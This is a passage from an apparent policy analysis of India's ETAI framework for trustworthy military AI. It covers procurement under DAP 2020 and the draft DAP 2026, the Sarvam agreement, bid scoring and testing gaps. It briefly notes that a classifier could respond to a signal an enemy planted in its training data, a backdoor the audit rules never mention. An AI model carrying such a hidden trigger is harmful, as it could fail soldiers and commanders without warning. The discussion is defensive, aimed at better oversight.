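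Shaw therefore criticises ETAI as "primarily technical" and lacking specific protocols for designing systems that keep their operators alert. The first criticism fits the published principles, which describe properties of systems. The second is harder to accept because the framework's criteria and measures are unpublished and might well cover operators. Shaw's concern about alertness is still a good one, since a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 may be more dangerous than one that is right 80 times if its users stop checking.

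It is unclear whether the policy names ETAI. Bose's review does not mention the framework, but it is short and could easily have left it out. Bose also wanted the policy to cover adversarial attacks and the manipulation of algorithms in more detail. Resistance to attack was one of General Chauhan's main themes when he launched ETAI, so a policy built around the framework would probably have covered it at length. This is slight evidence that HQ IDS drew little on ETAI. That would be strange, since HQ IDS works under the CDS, and Chauhan still held that post when the policy came out.

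### The Sarvam agreement

On 27 October 2026, Sarvam, a private Indian AI firm, announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS for projects across the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists the areas of collaboration as AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support. HQ IDS wants the results to be "secure, sovereign and scalable". Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Signs MoU With HQ IDS To Develop Indigenous AI Systems* (2026) says the two sides plan to develop and deploy applications.

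A memorandum of this kind usually records an intention to work together, not an order for a product. Still, the work would be a good test for ETAI, under whose guidelines developers should build in safeguards from data collection onwards. If Sarvam adapts a language model it has already trained for civilian customers, it will have collected the training data before the military project begins. An evaluator could examine Sarvam's records of that data, if the company shared them, and test the finished model on military questions. Some mistakes would be easier to catch than others. A mechanic will probably notice if a tool picks the wrong paragraph of a maintenance manual, but if a tool that summarises intelligence leaves out an important report, the commander may never know the report existed.

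## Whether anyone has to use ETAI

No public document requires Sarvam, or any other developer of Indian military AI, to use ETAI. The ministry may have issued an unpublished order, since armed forces keep many of their instructions confidential. Such an order would be easier to keep secret if it applied only to officers and government scientists, because the ministry would have to tell companies about any rule it expected them to follow. It could do so under a non-disclosure agreement, for which its purchasing rules include a standard form.

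### Orders, standards and DRDO's own projects

The most direct way to make ETAI mandatory would be an order from the defence minister, with or without advice from the DAIC. The 2019 order that created the council is a precedent, since it gave duties to every organisation in the ministry at once. But it came out more than five years before ETAI, and no later order about the framework has surfaced.

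The DAIPA could adopt ETAI as one of its standards for AI projects. None of the agency's standards appears to be public, and a standard usually binds a supplier only when a law, an order or a contract cites it. The ministry might adopt a civilian AI standard first. Gowri notes that the Bureau of Indian Standards, whose civilian standards the ministry also adopts, takes part in the international subcommittee responsible for AI standards.

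A requirement to use ETAI is most likely to exist within DRDO, which wrote the framework and already had AI guidelines for its own projects. DRDO probably expects its laboratories to follow ETAI, but this is an inference, because no published DRDO project rule names the framework. A DRDO rule also would not apply to a start-up that sold directly to the Army.

### The current purchasing rules

The Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) would apply to many more developers. It governs what the ministry and the service headquarters buy from the capital budget, such as weapons, vehicles and large software systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020* (2020) counts HQ IDS as a service headquarters, so a capital purchase by HQ IDS from Sarvam would come under the DAP. DRDO and the state-owned companies follow their own rules when they buy for themselves.

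Chapter VIII of the DAP, on information and communication systems, expressly includes AI. It applies to projects in which software is the main thing being developed and makes up more than half of the estimated value. A missile with a small neural network in its seeker would probably fall under the ordinary chapters because software is a minor part of its price, even though an error by the network could kill people.

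The chapter places some firm duties on suppliers. A bidder must agree either to share its source code or, if the code is not part of the sale, to open its premises to auditors, so that the buyer can check for malware and trapdoors. It must also accept a security audit by a firm approved by CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. If a DRDO laboratory is developing the system, any DRDO member of the committee that evaluates the technical bids must come from a different laboratory, so SAG could help examine a system made by CAIR.

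These checks suit ordinary software better than AI. A programmer can often find a trapdoor by reading the code. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers set during training, and an auditor can't usually tell from them whether it will mistake a bus for a missile launcher. A classifier could therefore pass the code audit and still fail in fog. It could also respond to a signal that an enemy had planted in its training data, which the chapter's 26 paragraphs never mention.

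They do not name ETAI either, which is unsurprising because ETAI came out in October 2024. The Ministry of Defence's web page *Defence Procurement Procedure / DAP*, which lists the versions of the procedure, showed no amendment later than April 2024 when it was archived in November 2025.

The DAP also provides that new ministry guidelines automatically replace any older ones it refers to. This rule could have brought ETAI into the DAP without an amendment, but Chapter VIII refers to no earlier guidelines on trustworthy AI that ETAI could replace. The closest provision is in an appendix on information security, which says buyers "may" refer to guidelines from relevant government agencies. This allows officers to consult ETAI but does not require them to.

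### The 2026 draft

In February 2026, the ministry published a draft of DAP 2026, which will replace DAP 2020 "once approved", according to the announcement reprinted in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure DAP 2026*. *Buying arms faster* (Business Standard, 10 November 2026) still describes DAP 2020 as governing procurement. No notice of approval has surfaced, so the 2020 rules were probably still in force at the start of December.

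Accounts of the draft mention AI mainly as a reason to buy faster. *India reforms defence procurement procedure* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that the draft cites developments in AI, drones and other fields when it calls for quicker purchases and upgrades. RNA Media mentions procurement protocols tailored to such fields. *Ministry of Defence releases draft Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA, also lists changes to testing. Subject experts would help set requirements and oversee trials, trials could have two stages, and the services could choose how to run quality assurance trials.

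Some of the changes would make it more important what a trial covers. Under the draft, a service that sponsors a prototype from iDEX, the ministry's innovation scheme, must place a pilot order if the prototype passes its trials (Pant and Ankit K, 2026, *The Many Firsts In India's New Defence Acquisition Policy*). If the trial of an AI system left out bad weather or attempts to deceive it, the service would still have to order a product that had not been tested in those conditions. The draft also provides for a "Fit for Indian Military Use" certificate, meant to reassure foreign buyers. The ministry could require an ETAI assessment before certifying AI products, but there is no sign that it plans to.

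The draft also allows trials to use simulation. Swarajya's *Six Flaws That Could Sink India's New Defence Procurement Code* (2026) supports this because field trials lasting two or three years are too slow for such technology, but says the equipment must be real and only the threats simulated. This condition is sensible for AI. A detector can be tested on thousands of rare situations in an afternoon using simulated footage, but one that does well on clean, computer-made images may do worse with a dusty lens.

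None of these accounts mentions ETAI or an equivalent test of whether an AI system is trustworthy. They summarise a long document and may omit a paragraph on the subject. Still, JSA's lawyers would have had good reason to mention a compulsory AI assessment, because it would have been new and relevant to the companies they advise.

### Buying an intrusion detector

No public record follows any of the 75 products shown in 2022 from the first request to daily use. The DAP makes it possible to work out the route for a typical one. Suppose an Indian company showed an intrusion detector at the exhibition, and the Army now wants a large number of them for a stretch of border. Most of the detector's value is in its software, so Chapter VIII applies. (If DRDO or a state-owned company had designed it, the purchase would follow another chapter, with joint project teams.)

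No published rule requires an ETAI assessment at any stage of this purchase. The last column of the table is inference about where one would be useful.

| Stage | What the DAP provides for | Where ETAI would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Army sets out functions, vulnerabilities and safeguards | Decide how much harm a failure could do and choose criteria to match |
| Funding | A statement of case, with test requirements, goes up for approval | Budget time and money for the assessment |
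| Development | A basic working version within 12 to 18 months of the contract | Apply the guidelines' measures to data and training |
| Trials | A field trial, a proof of concept or both | Test the detector against the criteria |
| Purchase | Selection by price, or by quality and price together | Set a pass mark that every bidder must reach |
| Use | Maintenance, patches and upgrades | Reassess the detector after retraining |

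The company collected its training images and built its prototype, perhaps with its own money or a grant from the DAIPA, before the formal purchase began. ETAI's guidelines would have been most useful during that work, but the company had not yet made a bid, so the DAP did not bind it.

The statement of case is the best place for the Army to introduce ETAI. It must contain "clearly defined test and evaluation requirements", so an officer has to think about testing before anyone approves the money. The Army then puts the trial method into its request for proposals. If it copied ETAI's criteria into that document and the contract, they would bind the winning company even without a general rule requiring them. The next buyer could leave them out, so whether a supplier had to meet ETAI's criteria would depend on its contract.

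When a field trial cannot evaluate a piece of software, bidders demonstrate a proof of concept in two or three defined scenarios. These can expose a fraud but are too few to establish reliability. For example, a system that detects intruders may have to work in four kinds of weather, by day and night, and against people who walk, crawl or drive. That makes 24 combinations, and three scenarios would cover only three of them. The DAP lets the Army arrange more trial time and a special test bed, but the buyer decides how much testing to do.

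Price could also outweigh a poor test result. For complex projects, the DAP allows a combined score of up to 60 per cent for technical quality, with the rest for price:

S = 0.6 × technical score + 0.4 × (100 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price)

Suppose one company scores 75 for quality and bids Rs 40 crore, while another scores 90 and bids Rs 60 crore. The first gets 45 points for quality and 40 for price, a total of 85. The second gets 54 and 26.7, a total of 80.7, and loses although its detector is better. The DAP sets a minimum technical score, but good marks for project management or company experience could make up for poor marks for performance in fog. If the Army wanted an ETAI assessment to protect the soldiers at the fence, it would need a separate pass mark that a low price could not offset.

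Once the detector is in use, the company will retrain it on new footage. The DAP sorts changes to a project mainly by cost, and the service headquarters can approve those worth up to 15 per cent of the software's basic value. Retraining may cost very little and still alter how the detector responds to every image. Under the chapter, the Army should plan to monitor software continuously while it is in use, which might reveal a sudden rise in false alarms. But the chapter's paragraphs on changes and upgrades do not require a new trial.

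### India's statements at the United Nations

The Government of India wrote in its 2025 submission, *AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, that India "is developing" ETAI, while Kamaljeet Sehrawat said in an October 2026 speech that India "has developed" the framework.

The explanation may be loose wording or revisions after the launch, but someone may also have copied the 2025 wording from a draft written before the launch. Or the text may have been complete from the start, and "developing" may have referred to what had to follow, such as testing tools and trained evaluators. The change of tense does not settle the matter, since IANS put "developing" in the headline of its report on the speech. The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

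Neither statement commits India to applying ETAI to any system. The submission supports international efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, as long as they address how armed forces use the technology, do not stigmatise the technology itself, and respect national jurisdiction. It also calls human judgement and oversight essential. Sehrawat called the framework "domestic". A foreign diplomat could reasonably conclude that India takes the subject seriously, but not that a particular Indian drone has passed an ETAI assessment.

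### Enforceable rules or flexible guidance

Gowri argues that India has built institutions for governing defence AI without giving them "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". In Gowri's account, the system relies on each organisation's internal practices, with no statutory penalties and no consequences for ignoring the principles. Gowri gives no example of an organisation ignoring them. Gowri also cites the European Union's AI Act as a possible model, though that law exempts systems used only for military purposes.

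The criticism is right about ETAI as far as the public record shows, but it puts too much weight on legislation. Soldiers follow many safety rules that Parliament never voted on, because their superiors can punish them if they don't. A purchasing contract can also bind a company without any new law. ETAI lacks, at least in public, a named person who must apply it and a consequence for failing to do so.

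Penalties would also have to be large enough to deter false claims. Swarajya criticises the draft DAP because a company that lied about its product's Indian content to win a Rs 500 crore contract would risk losing only Rs 25 to 50 crore. ETAI could have the same weakness if companies certified their own systems and the penalty for a false certificate was a small share of the contract price.

Pandit and Kishore, two lawyers at JSA, want India to strengthen its domestic structures for military AI and draw on good practice abroad. They see ETAI as a way to give soldiers, decision-makers and the public reason to trust the technology. The most ambitious way to strengthen those structures would be to create a regulator that could stop a purchase. This would help with a conflict of interest, since DRDO develops AI systems, wrote the framework for judging them and can advise on their trials. But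 the regulator would need staff who could test neural networks and held high security clearances, and Gowri says skilled people are already scarce. If it borrowed staff from DRDO, it would lose much of its independence.

There is a good case for keeping ETAI as guidance. Pant and Ankit K write that AI and similar technologies develop in cycles of 18 to 36 months, often less time than a single purchase takes. The war in Ukraine has made delay look even more dangerous. Business Standard cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that Ukraine cut the average time to acquire a new capability from about 11 years to 18 months. If a drone's software changed every week and each full assessment took three months, assessors could examine only about four of the 52 versions each year. A fixed list of tests in the DAP could also be out of date before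 the ministry amended it.

This argument is a good objection to rigid tests, but a much weaker one to a duty to assess. The DAP could require an assessment for every AI system and leave the methods to guidelines that DRDO revises as often as it likes. Because ETAI is risk-based, a small update to a low-risk tool might need only an automatic check.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the details. An enemy who knew that a classifier had barely passed its test in heavy rain could time an attack for heavy rain. A company that had the test images could train on them, making its score meaningless. In its 2020 comments on the DAP, CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, urged the ministry to prevent information from leaking too early in a purchase. The ministry could protect such details and still disclose whether an assessment is compulsory and who signs it.

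*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), recommends that governments publish what they expect from suppliers of military AI, including acceptable error rates, the confidence level a system's output must reach, the records a company must keep, and how the buyer will test the product. Companies could then design for these requirements from the start, which is cheaper than altering a finished system. India has published ETAI's five principles but none of these details.

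As a first step, Goussac and Boulanin suggest that purchasing rules refer explicitly to a country's own policies on responsible military AI. India had an opportunity to do this, because its draft DAP was open for comment in the month their report came out. If the draft is still awaiting approval, the ministry could add a sentence requiring an ETAI assessment. Other governments' practice is also unclear. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how any of the governments they studied were applying their principles when they bought AI.

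The ministry could publish its expectations without publishing the tests. For example, it could announce that every border detector must pass an independent trial, stay below a stated rate of false alarms and come with a record of its training data, while keeping the trial footage secret.
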